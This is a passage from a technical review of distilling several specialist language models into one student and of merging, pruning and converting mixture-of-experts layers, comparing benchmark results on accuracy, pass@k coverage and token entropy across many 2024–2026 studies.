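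The rare large differences can matter a lot. In a test with one teacher, Lin and colleagues trained a student only on the tokens to which the teacher gave a much higher probability than the student did. These were under 1.5% of all tokens, but the student did about as well as one trained on every token. So Gao and colleagues' figure of 0.62% doesn't rule out conflict. The tokens they removed may have contained much of what distinguished each specialist, which would explain why the student got worse without them.

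Tian and colleagues also give direct evidence that the two measures can diverge. They sorted batches of responses by how much the teachers disagreed about tokens. For medicine, the teachers' updates conflicted in 76% of the batches with the most disagreement, but also in 46% of those with the least.

The choice of teachers may explain some of the remaining difference. Gao and colleagues' specialists all came from the student's checkpoint. Tian and colleagues' medical teacher had 8 billion parameters and a different base from the 4-billion-parameter mathematics and code teachers, so the conflict might reflect its origin as much as its subject. But in Liang and colleagues' public test, the medical specialist came from the student's checkpoint, and plain distillation still reduced accuracy on medical exam questions from 69.5% to 67.2%. Of the five specialists, this one had the lowest overlap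 with the student, at 66.2%. Distance from the student may therefore matter more than origin or subject. However, the test had no student trained by the medical specialist alone, so conflict with the other domains may not have caused the fall.

Uneven training and conflicting updates can also occur together. When Tian and colleagues applied Gao and colleagues' balancing method to code and medicine, medical accuracy rose from 40.8% to 47.3%, almost as high as with the medical teacher alone. When they applied it to all three domains, medical accuracy was 38.8%. Balancing the domains seems a sensible first step, but it may not be enough when a teacher is far from the student.

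### One teacher for each question

These benchmarks are good evidence that specialisation across inputs can survive consolidation, in the sense that one student can score close to the mathematics specialist on mathematics and the code specialist on code. The student can do this while answering differently from the specialist. Before refinement, Liang and colleagues' student achieved 96.9% of the general reasoning specialist's score, although only 77% of the two models' most likely tokens overlapped.

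The tests don't measure how much the student's reasoning varies on a single question. Each prompt has one assigned teacher, so the student never has to preserve different specialists' approaches to the same question. Chang and colleagues always chose the most likely token, which gives one answer per question. Gao and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each AIME problem and Ma and colleagues sampled 32, but both reported average accuracy rather than pass@k. Most of the specialists had also gone through reinforcement learning, which may have narrowed their range of methods before distillation.

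Xu and colleagues had several teachers score the same response. Their target multiplies the student's starting probabilities by the change that each teacher's training made. With three teachers, this gave an average mathematics score 4.1 points higher than combining the teachers without subtracting what the teachers had inherited. But this single target, like a geometric mean of the teachers, can still give little weight to tokens that only some of them favour. The student may therefore gain accuracy from several teachers while losing the approaches on which they differ.

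## Benchmark tests of varied reasoning on a single question

One student can keep most of its specialists' skill, as measured by average accuracy, but that measure doesn't show whether the student still has several ways of approaching the same question. To test that, researchers sample many answers to each question and measure how much the extra attempts help. Distilled students tend to gain less from extra attempts than their teachers do, or than similar models trained by reinforcement learning. Whether this counts as a loss depends on the baseline, because a student with a narrower range than its teacher can still solve far more problems than it did before distillation.

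### Where the student loses the teacher's uncertainty

In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) distilled Qwen3-8B into three smaller Qwen3 models, using reverse KL on the students' own solutions to mathematics problems. They had the teacher and the 1.7-billion-parameter student write solutions to AIME problems, and computed the entropy of each model's prediction at every token. The entropy was 1.0 or more at 18.5% of the teacher's tokens but only 6.8% of the student's. The two models had similar shares of tokens with entropy between 0.1 and 1.0. High-entropy tokens often mark points where a solution could continue in several ways, so the student had lost uncertainty mainly where alternatives exist. But the two models wrote different solutions, which may account for part of the gap.

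A simulation suggests that reverse KL also gives a poor training signal at such points. The simulated teacher had 80 options and favoured five of them, while the student could sample only from its own ten most likely options. The student's top choice changed about 7 times during training when the teacher was confident and 84 times when the teacher spread its probability more widely. In the second case, the student's top ten also kept changing throughout.

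Jin and colleagues' remedy is to keep reverse KL at every token and add forward KL where the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8, which happens at 15% to 20% of tokens. The table shows their results averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, with eight answers per problem. Each cell gives mean accuracy, then pass@8.

| Training | 0.6B student | 1.7B student | 4B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the teacher's text | 18.5% / 34.7% | 28.5% / 47.2% | 36.6% / 58.0% |
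| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 20.2% / 36.7% | 30.4% / 48.4% | 41.8% / 56.5% |
| On-policy distillation | 19.8% / 36.6% | 30.2% / 48.3% | 41.5% / 56.7% |
| Entropy-aware distillation | 20.9% / 37.9% | 31.2% / 50.7% | 43.3% / 61.8% |

On-policy distillation made the 4B student about five points more accurate than distillation on the teacher's text did, but its coverage, measured by pass@8, was slightly lower. Entropy-aware distillation did better than either method on both measures. The improvement in pass@8 was largest for the 4B student, but that student also trained on harder problems, so size may not be the reason. In tests of the 1.7B student on AIME with up to 128 answers per problem, the advantage of entropy-aware distillation over plain on-policy distillation grew with the number of answers.

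In further tests of the 1.7B student on four of the benchmarks, forward KL alone didn't improve coverage. Average pass@8 was 47.9% with reverse KL alone and 47.3% with forward KL alone, but 50.7% with the entropy-aware combination. Adding forward KL at every token gave 51.1%, so restricting it to uncertain tokens wasn't necessary for coverage, although the restriction did improve average accuracy.

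Jin and colleagues also tried rewarding the student directly for high entropy. This kept its entropy about as high as their own method did, but pass@8 was 49.4%, and the student's predictions at uncertain points were further from the teacher's. Like the uniform student in the four-answer example, a student can therefore be as uncertain as its teacher without considering the same alternatives.

### Small updates that add up

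In *Influence-Directed Distillation*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual updates that reduce entropy. They used the form of on-policy distillation that takes the least compute, in which the teacher scores only the token the student generated at each position. The teachers for mathematics were copies of the student trained further with reinforcement learning, so teacher and student were the same size. The table averages the results over four mathematics competitions.

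| Model | 8B, pass@1 | 8B, pass@16 | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 23.3% | 40.0% | 19.6% | 47.3% |
| Teacher | 47.6% | 67.5% | 42.2% | 67.5% |
| On-policy distillation | 46.4% | 65.0% | 41.0% | 63.6% |
| Entropy-aware distillation | 47.7% | 67.6% | 42.1% | 65.9% |
| Influence-directed distillation | 47.8% | 70.0% | 42.2% | 68.4% |

Plain on-policy distillation gave both students about 95% of the teacher's advantage in pass@1. In pass@16, it gave the 8B student 91% of the advantage and the 4B student 81%. The students thus acquired most of the teacher's range, though a smaller share of it than of the teacher's typical accuracy.

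Whether an update lowers entropy depends on how likely the token already was. Suppose the student writes token y, to which it gives probability p_y and the teacher gives q_y. To a first approximation, the change in the student's entropy is proportional to A · D, where

A = ln(q_y / p_y)

D = Σ p_i² (ln p_i + H) − p_y (ln p_y + H),

and H is the student's current entropy. If the student gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, D is −0.14 for the first token and about +0.33 and +0.32 for the others. When the teacher favours the written token more than the student does, A is positive. The update then lowers entropy if the student wrote its most likely token and raises entropy if it wrote one of the other two.

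Most of the entropy loss came from tokens on which teacher and student nearly agreed. Each of these updates had a tiny effect, but there were a great many of them. Yang and colleagues therefore multiply every entropy-lowering update by

|q_y − p_y| / (q_y + p_y)

and leave the rest alone. If the student gives a token 0.50 and the teacher gives it 0.52, an entropy-lowering update keeps only 2% of its strength. If the teacher gives it 0.10, the update keeps 67%. Large corrections therefore remain mostly intact.

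With this change, both students had a higher average pass@16 than their teachers. Completely removing the entropy-lowering updates kept entropy even higher, but it reduced the 4B student's pass@1 on AIME 2024 from 56.7% to 52.1%, because some of those updates also correct the student's mistakes.

The exact size of the improvement is uncertain. These competitions have 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Seven of the eight pass@16 scores for influence-directed distillation equal a whole number of problems, as do seven of the teachers' eight, but none of the scores for plain distillation do. Yang and colleagues describe drawing 128 answers per problem, and scores estimated from that many answers would rarely equal a whole number of problems. They may have estimated some scores from fewer answers, which would make differences of a few points unreliable.

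The differences were smaller on coding tests. On MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks, plain distillation raised the 4B student's pass@1 from 64.6% to 69.5% but lowered its pass@16 from 73.5% to 72.9%. Influence-directed distillation raised both, to 71.6% and 73.8%. On LiveCodeBench, a harder set, both methods raised pass@1 and pass@16.

### Narrower than the teacher but broader than before

Distillation can also widen a model's coverage. Yue and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) that a student can learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger teacher, while reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

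The rise in the 8B student's pass@16 from 40.0% to 65.0% after plain distillation fits this argument but doesn't establish it, because 16 attempts are too few to tell new abilities from greater reliability. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a pass@16 of 0.56 on it. If training raises its success rate to 30%, pass@16 rises to more than 0.99, even though the model could already solve the problem. With several hundred attempts, pass@k on such a problem would be close to 1 both before and after training, so any remaining gain would have to come from problems the model almost never solved before.

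The teachers in this test also got their higher pass@16 from reinforcement learning on the student model, so the student may have learned reliability from them rather than new methods. A better test of Yue and colleagues' argument would use a teacher trained from a different model and measure the student's pass@k at a large k before and after distillation.

### A teacher that sees one correct answer

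Self-distillation uses the same model as teacher and student, but gives the teacher extra information. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, studied a version with three steps:

1. The student writes several answers to a question, and an automatic check identifies the correct ones.
2. The developer picks one of the correct answers at random and adds it to the teacher's context as a demonstration. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student.
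3. Training reduces the reverse KL between the student, which sees only the question, and the teacher.

Each demonstration makes the teacher behave slightly differently, so the student is in effect learning from many teachers. Let π_0 be the starting model and β the strength of a penalty for moving away from it. If the teacher stays fixed at π_0, the best possible student is

π*(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp(mean of i(y; d) / (1 + β)),

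i(y; d) = ln(π_0(y | d) / π_0(y)).

Here d is a demonstration, and i(y; d) measures how much more likely answer y becomes when d is in the context. Two correct answers keep their original probability ratio only if the demonstrations help both equally.

Common methods have an advantage because they supply most of the demonstrations. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 80% of the time and by method B 20% of the time, both correctly, and a demonstration triples the odds of the method it uses. With no penalty, the odds of A rise from 4 to 4 · 3^(0.8 − 0.2), or about 7.7, raising A's share to 89%. Another round starting from this student raises it to 95%. At the exact optimum of reinforcement learning with equal rewards, A's share would stay at 80%.

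Nicolicioiu and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a simulation with 100 actions in four equal blocks, where actions in the first and third blocks earned the same reward. The teacher multiplied the student's probabilities by a bell curve centred on a correct action the student had sampled. GRPO with a KL penalty kept both rewarded blocks. At every penalty strength they tried, self-distillation settled on the block to which the starting model gave slightly more probability. The bell curve assumes that a demonstration mainly helps similar answers, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism but can't show that language models work this way.

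The language-model test used multiple-choice science questions in four subjects, with 16 answers per question.

| Model | Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| | Self-distillation, one demonstration | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| | Self-distillation, three demonstrations | 73.4% | 78.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| | Self-distillation, one demonstration | 69.1% | 75.5% |
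| | Self-distillation, three demonstrations | 68.7% | 75.3% |

Self-distillation gave both models a higher average pass@1 than GRPO but a lower average pass@16. The largest pass@16 gap was in biology, where Olmo scored 80.9% with GRPO and 56.4% with self-distillation. In materials science, however, Olmo scored higher on both measures with self-distillation. The version with three demonstrations averaged the student's loss over three teachers, each shown a different correct answer, but pass@16 barely changed.

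The Qwen result compares two separately trained models. The model trained with GRPO scored 71.9% on pass@1 and 83.6% on pass@16, while the model trained by self-distillation scored 73.4% and 78.5%. The comparison doesn't include the model before training, so it can't show that self-distillation reduced the model's coverage. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation, misreports the result as a change within one model, in which self-distillation adds 1.5 points to pass@1 and takes 5.1 points off pass@16.

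Pass@16 is also a poor measure of reasoning on multiple-choice questions. Random guessing among four options gives a pass@1 of 25% but a pass@16 of 99%. Some of GRPO's advantage may therefore come from less consistent answers rather than a wider range of sound reasoning.

### Counting distinct routes

Pass@k counts correct answers, not the methods used to reach them, so Nicolicioiu and colleagues also devised a task in which they could count the methods directly.

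The model receives a graph in which several chains lead from a starting point. Each chain consists of items of one kind, such as birds or fruits, and more than one reaches the target. In the training graphs, some correct paths have 11 nodes and others have 15, so the shorter ones are easier to learn. The test measures how many routes the model explores by counting the different kinds of item in 64 answers.

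Qwen3-1.7B explored the fewest routes after self-distillation. GRPO preserved somewhat more, and GRPO with an extra reward for using different chains preserved many more. The self-distilled model did well on ordinary graphs with one attempt, but further attempts added little. It failed almost completely on a harder set in which broken links had removed some solutions, while models that had learned several routes could solve those problems. These results are stronger evidence of lost variety than the science test, but they cover only one small model on an artificial task.

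Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained students on demonstrations from other models, with several correct solutions to each graph, and varied how diverse the sets were. The students explored few routes even when the demonstrations were more varied. Robert and Qader nevertheless cite this work in advising developers to choose demonstrations that are diverse as well as correct.

Token entropy did not reliably track these differences. In the graph task, it was about the same for GRPO with and without the diversity reward, although the two models explored very different numbers of routes. In the science test, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the GRPO models but lower pass@16. A method that restores a student's token entropy may therefore leave its range of approaches unchanged.

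Reverse KL may not be the only cause of narrowing in self-distillation. Robert and Qader note that another version, OPSD, uses forward KL, and they attribute the narrowing to the information in the teacher's context. When the teacher can see the solution, it gives less probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often come before a change of approach. The student then learns to use these words less, even though it doesn't have the solution. Robert and Qader suggest that the more directly the extra information implies the answer, the more the student will narrow, but acknowledge that no study has tested this prediction.

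### Distilling a debate into one student

Agents in a debate may approach a question differently even when they agree on the answer. Several teams have trained small student models on such debates, but they have mainly tested whether the student answers correctly, which doesn't show how many of the agents' approaches it can use.

*SMAGDi* (Aluru, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports compressing a 40-billion-parameter system into a 6-billion-parameter student that keeps 88% of the original's accuracy. The original is one 8-billion-parameter Llama model playing five roles (lawyer, scientist, mathematician, ethicist and historian), so the 40 billion figure counts the same model five times. The student is two 3-billion-parameter models, one that breaks a question into parts and one that answers them.

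| System | StrategyQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Five-role debate | 84.2% | 76.4% |
| One 8B model, fine-tuned | 77.9% | 69.4% |
| Distilled pair of 3B models | 74.6% | 66.1% |
| One 3B model, fine-tuned | 67.9% | 62.4% |

A 3B model fine-tuned on the same tasks, without any debate, reached more than 80% of the debate's accuracy. The distilled pair closed 41% of the remaining gap on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 26% on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Some of this gain may come from using two models. Aluru and colleagues scored only whether the final answer was correct, so the results don't show whether the student can still reason like the ethicist or the historian.

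In AgentArk, Luo and colleagues made more effort to preserve different lines of reasoning. They had five copies of a model debate each question for up to three rounds. A larger model then checked the final answers and selected correct solutions that differed in structure, for example in how they divided up the problem. The full dataset had about 342,000 questions and two million solutions. They trained one student directly on the selected solutions and another using GRPO with a reward model that scored each step.

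The step-reward student improved more consistently across tests than the one trained on the varied solutions. Luo and colleagues also measured how predictable the students' reasoning was, and had another model rate qualities such as coherence and self-checking. These ratings describe how well a student reasons in one solution, but don't show whether it would solve the problem differently on another attempt. In the experiments with planted styles, giving every problem several kinds of solution preserved variety until reinforcement learning removed it. The student trained directly on the varied solutions might therefore have kept more approaches than the step-reward student, even though it was less consistently accurate.

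Zhou, Wang and colleagues took almost the opposite approach in *Overtaught, Underlearned* (2026), removing correct solutions that seemed repetitive. From recorded discussions among GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, they grouped each question's solutions by the circumstances in which they arose, such as correcting an earlier mistake. They kept a few solutions from each group, which cut the number of training solutions by nearly 40%. The student model then attempted the training questions alone and was given new training material, mostly on the questions it had missed.

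A student based on Mistral-7B averaged 74.3% over four tasks, compared with about 69.8% for an earlier method that trained on all the correct solutions. The test used one answer per question, always choosing the most likely token, so it measured only accuracy. Zhou and colleagues identified repeated solutions by comparing weighted averages of their words' representations. This ignores word order, so it could discard a solution that uses the same vocabulary and numbers as another but makes a different argument.

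In *MAD-OPD* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the debate takes place during training. Two teachers discuss the problem for two rounds and rate their own confidence, then both score the student's tokens with the discussion in their context. The more confident teacher has moderately more influence. For example, confidence ratings of 90 and 70 out of 100 give weights of 55% and 45%.

For coding, Wang and colleagues chose reverse KL so that the student would settle on one coherent way to write a program. In five of six setups, combining two teachers without a debate produced worse code than using the stronger teacher alone. They attribute this to mixing incompatible programs. With teachers of 14 and 8 billion parameters and a 4-billion-parameter student, average coding accuracy was 44.4% with one teacher, 42.0% with two that didn't debate and 48.1% with two that did. Much of the benefit may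 therefore come from resolving the teachers' differences before the student learns from them.

This student also beat its 14-billion-parameter teacher on LiveCodeBench, by 4.3 points on single attempts and 10.3 points on the best of 16. The larger advantage with 16 attempts suggests that aiming for one coherent program didn't limit the student to one solution. But the score depends only on whether a program works, so the successful attempts could all use the same algorithm.

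## Measurements inside mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, researchers can record which experts the router selects for each token and what each expert outputs, which tests of the model's answers can't show. They can repeat these measurements after merging or removing experts, or after further training. The results mostly concern how experts specialise across inputs, and they are easy to misread because an expert in a language model is not much like a human expert.

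### What experts specialise in

Each expert processes one token at a time, within one layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which several of these studies use, has 128 experts in each layer and activates eight of them per token, which allows about 1.4 trillion combinations per layer. The combination can change at every token, so no single expert carries out a line of reasoning.

Experts differ from one another, but often not by subject. Many respond to particular kinds of token, such as punctuation or the indentation in code, or perform one step of the network's internal calculation. *Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues, 2024) notes that routers trained in the standard way use the experts about equally across subjects. It also cites a finding that a mixture of experts can work well even when a fixed random rule assigns each input token to an expert based only on which token it is. The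 experts are therefore not separate reasoners with different viewpoints.

The subject of a text still has some influence on which experts matter. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) shrank several models by removing or merging a quarter or half of the experts in each layer. When they used general web text to decide which experts mattered, coding accuracy collapsed, in some cases to 0%. When they used programming examples instead, the models were much better at coding. Some experts must therefore matter far more for code than for ordinary prose.

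### Why merging experts loses information

Developers merge experts to save memory, since a mixture-of-experts model must store all its experts even though it uses only a few at a time. This merging combines experts within a layer of one model, not whole models. Lasby and colleagues derived the error introduced by merging two experts, i and j.

For a given token, let the router give the experts the weights g_i and g_j, and let r = g_i / (g_i + g_j) be expert i's share. If their outputs are f_i and f_j, together they contribute

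g_i f_i + g_j f_j = (g_i + g_j) · [r f_i + (1 − r) f_j].

Common merging methods replace the pair with a single expert and give it the summed weight, g_i + g_j. Suppose the new expert outputs a fixed mixture, α f_i + (1 − α) f_j. The layer's output then changes by

(g_i + g_j) · (r − α) · (f_i − f_j).

The router could vary r from token to token, but α is the same for every token. The best choice for α is roughly the average of r. If the three factors vary almost independently, the mean squared error is then about

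mean of (g_i + g_j)² · variance of r · mean of ‖f_i − f_j‖².

Suppose the router alternates between the weights (0.45, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.45). The summed weight stays at 0.5, and r, the first expert's share of it, alternates between 0.9 and 0.1, so its variance is 0.16. If the squared gap between the experts' outputs is 1, the error from merging is 0.25 × 0.16 × 1 = 0.04. If r never changed, the error would be 0, however different the experts were. If the router instead switched between using only one expert and only the other, the variance would rise to 0.25 and the error to 0.0625. Merging therefore causes the most error when the experts handle different inputs.

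Removing an expert (pruning) has no effect in that layer on tokens the router wouldn't have sent to that expert. For other tokens, the router substitutes the next-best expert, which may produce a very different output. But the router can still weight each remaining expert separately, so the error from pruning has no term for the variance of r.

Cao, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Low-rank Basis Factorization for Data-free Mixture-of-Experts Compression*, derived a matching formula for pruning. They assumed that expert i replaces expert j with the best possible weight for each token. The error is the mean of g_j² times the squared length of the part of f_j perpendicular to f_i. In the example above, if the two outputs are equally long and perpendicular, the pruning error is about 0.051, slightly more than the merging error. If the outputs point in the same direction and differ only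 in length, the pruning error is zero, while the merging error is still 0.04.

The formulas show what each method loses but don't establish that either is better in general, as Lasby and colleagues acknowledge. The formulas also treat merging as averaging the experts' outputs, whereas real methods average their weights, which can give quite different results.

### Merged and pruned models compared

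To see the effect inside real models, Lasby and colleagues recorded each expert's average output on samples of web text and plotted the outputs in two dimensions. In models with many experts per layer, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, merging pulled the outputs towards the centre of the plot. The contraction was mild in early layers, but in late layers the spread shrank by a factor of up to 100. The contraction was less apparent in models with only 8 or 16 experts per layer. Pruning didn't move the remaining experts' outputs, because it doesn't alter those experts. Some contraction after merging is inevitable, since averages vary less than the values averaged, so benchmarks are a better guide to how much the loss matters.

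REAP, the pruning method in these tests, scores each expert by multiplying its router weight by the size of its output and averaging the result over only the tokens routed to that expert. Suppose one expert is active on 1% of tokens with a weighted output of 3, and another is active on 50% with a weighted output of 1. Averaged over all tokens, their scores would be 0.03 and 0.5, and the first expert would be pruned. REAP scores them 3 and 1, so it keeps the first expert even though it is rarely used.

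The table shows the results after halving the number of experts, with no retraining. M-SMoE and HC-SMoE are merging methods.

| Model | Version | Coding | Mathematics | Creative writing | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Original | 55.8 | 88.7 | 81.1 | 72.1 |
| | M-SMoE | 39.7 | 83.1 | 72.5 | 45.1 |
| | HC-SMoE | 36.4 | 72.8 | 0.8 | 54.2 |
| | REAP | 54.1 | 85.7 | 71.8 | 50.3 |
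| GLM-4.5-Air | Original | 58.0 | 88.2 | 83.9 | 74.7 |
| | M-SMoE | 28.4 | 46.5 | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| | HC-SMoE | 41.9 | 70.0 | 59.3 | 56.4 |
| | REAP | 51.5 | 85.7 | 75.4 | 55.4 |

Pruning was clearly better for coding and mathematics, while HC-SMoE, a merging method, was slightly better on multiple-choice questions. Multiple-choice questions only require a model to compare the probabilities of given answers, but a model that writes its own answer has to continue from any mistakes it has already made. The merged models' predictions also diverged faster from the original model's as an answer grew longer. Earlier studies had favoured merging, probably because they relied on multiple-choice tests.

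HC-SMoE gets better results partly because it leaves many important experts unchanged. It merges the rest into a few clusters, some containing tens of experts. When Lasby and colleagues limited clusters to 32 experts, coding performance fell sharply.

Pruning also loses knowledge, even when coding scores barely change. Kimi-K2, a trillion-parameter model, has 384 experts per layer. Removing half of them with REAP lowered its coding score only from 63.1 to 62.4, but its multiple-choice score fell from 78.0 to 64.3 and its multi-turn tool-use score fell from 35.5 to 16.4.

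Lasby and colleagues also measured how varied the text was by giving 100 programming questions to versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B with half the experts and counting distinct word sequences in the output. The merged models' text was much more repetitive than the original's, while the pruned model's was only slightly more so. This suggests that merging reduced variety in wording, but it is only weak evidence about methods of reasoning.

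The advantage of pruning may depend on how many experts a model has. Cao and colleagues used their formulas to calculate the error from pruning and from merging in Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B. Both errors were above zero in every layer and rose by three to four orders of magnitude from the first layers to the last. Part of that rise could reflect larger outputs in later layers, since the formulas measure absolute error. The researchers then removed or merged a quarter of the experts and measured how much each layer's output changed relative to its original size. Merging changed the output more in Qwen3, but pruning changed it more in Mixtral, which has only eight experts per layer and so gives the router few substitutes for a missing one. Their own method, which keeps the router and every expert but compresses the weights, caused the smallest change in every layer of both models.

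How merging compares with pruning may also depend on the merging method. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, REAM, that averages experts according to their router weights and can outperform pruning. This doesn't necessarily contradict the REAP results, because the merging methods in those tests weighted experts by how often the router used them. According to the REAP formula, merging introduces little error when the two experts are similar or the router mixes them in nearly constant proportions, so a method that finds such groups could do well.

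### Converting experts into a dense network

A developer can go further and remove the router altogether. The result is a dense network, which uses all its parameters for every token. Kim and colleagues converted Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 30 billion parameters, into a dense model with 3.3 billion:

1. In each layer, score the 128 experts and select some of them.
2. If there are more than eight, sort them into eight groups and average the weights within each group.
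3. Join the eight resulting networks side by side into one large network, and scale their outputs by fixed amounts in place of the router's changing weights.
4. Distil the original model into the new one.

The researchers tried all 350 combinations of seven ways to score experts, five ways to group them, two ways to scale their outputs and five expert counts. They first measured how well each resulting model predicted text without further training, then distilled the best version for each of the 35 pairs of scoring and grouping methods.

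The choice of experts mattered most. Selecting the experts that the router used most often gave an average accuracy of about 37% across five benchmarks. Selecting experts that the router weighted heavily when it used them, even if it rarely did, raised accuracy to 40–41%. Also requiring the selected experts to differ from one another gave the best results, 42–43%.

To do this, they chose the set of experts with the largest determinant of a matrix that records each expert's importance and how similar the experts' outputs are. For two equally important experts with outputs of length 1, the determinant is 1 − c², where c is the similarity between the outputs. It is 0.99 if the similarity is 0.1 but only 0.19 if the similarity is 0.9, so a near-duplicate adds little. In practice, they added experts one at a time, each time picking the one that increased the determinant most.

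The seven best models all used eight experts per layer with no averaging. Averaging more experts often gave better text prediction before distillation but lower accuracy afterwards. With one scoring method, for example, eight unaveraged experts reached 42.5% accuracy and sixteen averaged in pairs reached 40.5%. The search selected versions by their text prediction before distillation, so it may have discarded some that would have done better afterwards.

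In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a smaller mixture of experts, averaging raised accuracy by 1.1 points when the selection favoured frequently used experts, probably because many of these were near-duplicates. It lowered accuracy by 1.3 points when the selection favoured varied experts. Careful selection also helped less when there were fewer experts to choose from. The gap between the best and worst methods of scoring experts was 7.1 points with 128 experts per layer, 4.3 with 64 and 1.6 with 32.

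After longer training, on about four billion tokens, the best converted model averaged 58.1%. A model of about the same size, made by pruning a dense 32-billion-parameter model in one step, averaged 51.8%, 6.3 points less, after the same amount of distillation. In shorter runs, pruning and distilling the dense model in several stages reduced the converted model's lead from about 10 points to 3.2.

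The original model scored 79.7%, so most of the experts' knowledge was still missing. When the converted model had to write out its reasoning on general knowledge questions, more than half its answers were incoherent or got stuck in repetition. The converted model also no longer has a router choosing among 128 experts. It runs the same eight selected experts on every token in fixed proportions, although different inputs can still activate different units within them.

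Forward KL outperformed reverse KL by 6.2 points here. Liang and colleagues found the opposite when they distilled domain specialists. Their student started close to its teachers and trained on its own responses, while the converted model started with most of its network missing and trained on web text. A student in that position probably benefits more from learning the full range of the teacher's predictions than from concentrating on the most likely ones.

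### Knowledge in the inactive experts

Ordinary distillation uses only the experts that the teacher's router selects. In *Every Expert Matters*, Kim, Chu and Yang (2025) asked whether the other experts could also help train the student. Their teachers were Llama-MoE models, one of which activates 4 of its 16 experts per layer. In most layers, the active experts received less than half of the router's total probability. This alone is weak evidence that the inactive experts are useful, because load balancing during training also spreads probability across experts.

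The stronger evidence came from activating more experts during distillation. Raising the number above four improved the student's answers to instructions, except when all 16 were activated. The teacher's own answers didn't necessarily improve. Kim, Chu and Yang suggest that load balancing sends similar inputs to different experts during training, which scatters related knowledge among them. One of their methods runs the teacher several times on the same text, each time with a different random set of 15 experts. The student has a single output, so it learns a blend of the teacher's predictions, as a student of an ensemble does.

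Kim and colleagues tested the same idea with Qwen3's 128 experts and found a smaller effect. Activating 16 experts instead of 8 raised the student's accuracy by 0.7 points, but activating 64 lowered it by 0.7 and activating all 128 by 1.6. The next few experts in the router's ranking seem to hold useful knowledge about an input, while those much further down mostly add noise.

### Domain experts under further training

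Developers can build experts that specialise by subject. In Branch-Train-MiX, Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained separate copies of Llama-2 7B on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. They used the feed-forward networks from the three copies and the original model as four experts, and averaged the models' other weights. They then trained the combined model, including a new router, on data from all the domains.

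The separate copies had specialized. The mathematics copy solved 39.5% of GSM8K problems, compared with 14.7% for the original model, while the code copy's score on a trivia test fell from 58.5% to 29.9%. The combined model kept much of their skill in mathematics and code without this forgetting. It also did better on every task than a system that kept the copies whole and averaged the predictions of the most relevant ones.

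However, training everything together can blur the experts' roles. The router may send no data to one expert, which then receives no training signal and can't recover. To prevent this, Sukhbaatar and colleagues added a loss that rewards equal use of the experts, but this can conflict with specialisation by subject. If a batch of training data is mostly code, the loss pushes some of that code towards the mathematics and Wikipedia experts.

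Specialised models may also become too different to combine well. In *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization*, Pari, Jelassi and Agrawal (2024) fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, a small early language model, on mathematics or code, then combined them for a task that required both. At first, specialising the copies further improved the combined model. After a point, each copy kept improving in its own domain but the combined model got worse, while the copies' internal representations grew less alike. Choosing the mixture for each token worked better than using a fixed mixture.

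BAR, a newer method from *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026), limits both problems. It trains each new expert alongside a frozen copy of the original model's feed-forward networks, which keeps the experts from drifting too far apart. It then combines the experts, averages the shared layers and trains only the router. The table compares the merged model with the separate experts and with the paper's own version of Branch-Train-MiX.

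| Domain | Starting model | Separate expert | BAR | Branch-Train-MiX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.6 | 55.8 | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Code | 11.8 | 50.4 | 49.9 | 32.1 |
| Tool use | 25.3 | 46.4 | 45.6 | 47.9 |
| Safety | 51.3 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 93.9 |
| Chat | 48.9 | – | 38.7 | 36.4 |

BAR's recovery rate over the four new domains was about 99%. Averaging whole models that had gone through the same stages of training produced a model with an overall score of 6.5, compared with BAR's 49.1. The experts also stayed fairly independent, since replacing the code expert with a better one raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9 and changed the mathematics score by only 0.4.

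BAR's success doesn't show that domain experts survive joint training, because BAR freezes them once it combines them. Freezing an expert also doesn't guarantee that its behaviour survives. The frozen copy was meant to preserve the original model's abilities, but the chat score still fell by about ten points.

The router also doesn't simply send each question to the matching expert. BAR achieved these scores with all five experts active on every token. With four active, the overall score was 48.2. With only one, the mathematics score fell to 12.2 and code to 10.3, both lower than the starting model's scores. If the router had reliably ranked the mathematics expert first for mathematics, the mathematics score with one expert should have been much higher. Part of the fall may have occurred because each expert learned to work alongside the frozen copy, not alone.

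Ordinary fine-tuning can reassign tokens to different experts. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *AME-TS*, measured this in a model that forecasts time series, such as shop sales. They computed routing consistency, the share of tokens whose top-ranked expert was the same as before fine-tuning. In a standard mixture of experts, consistency fell from about 0.73 early in fine-tuning to about 0.40 by the end.

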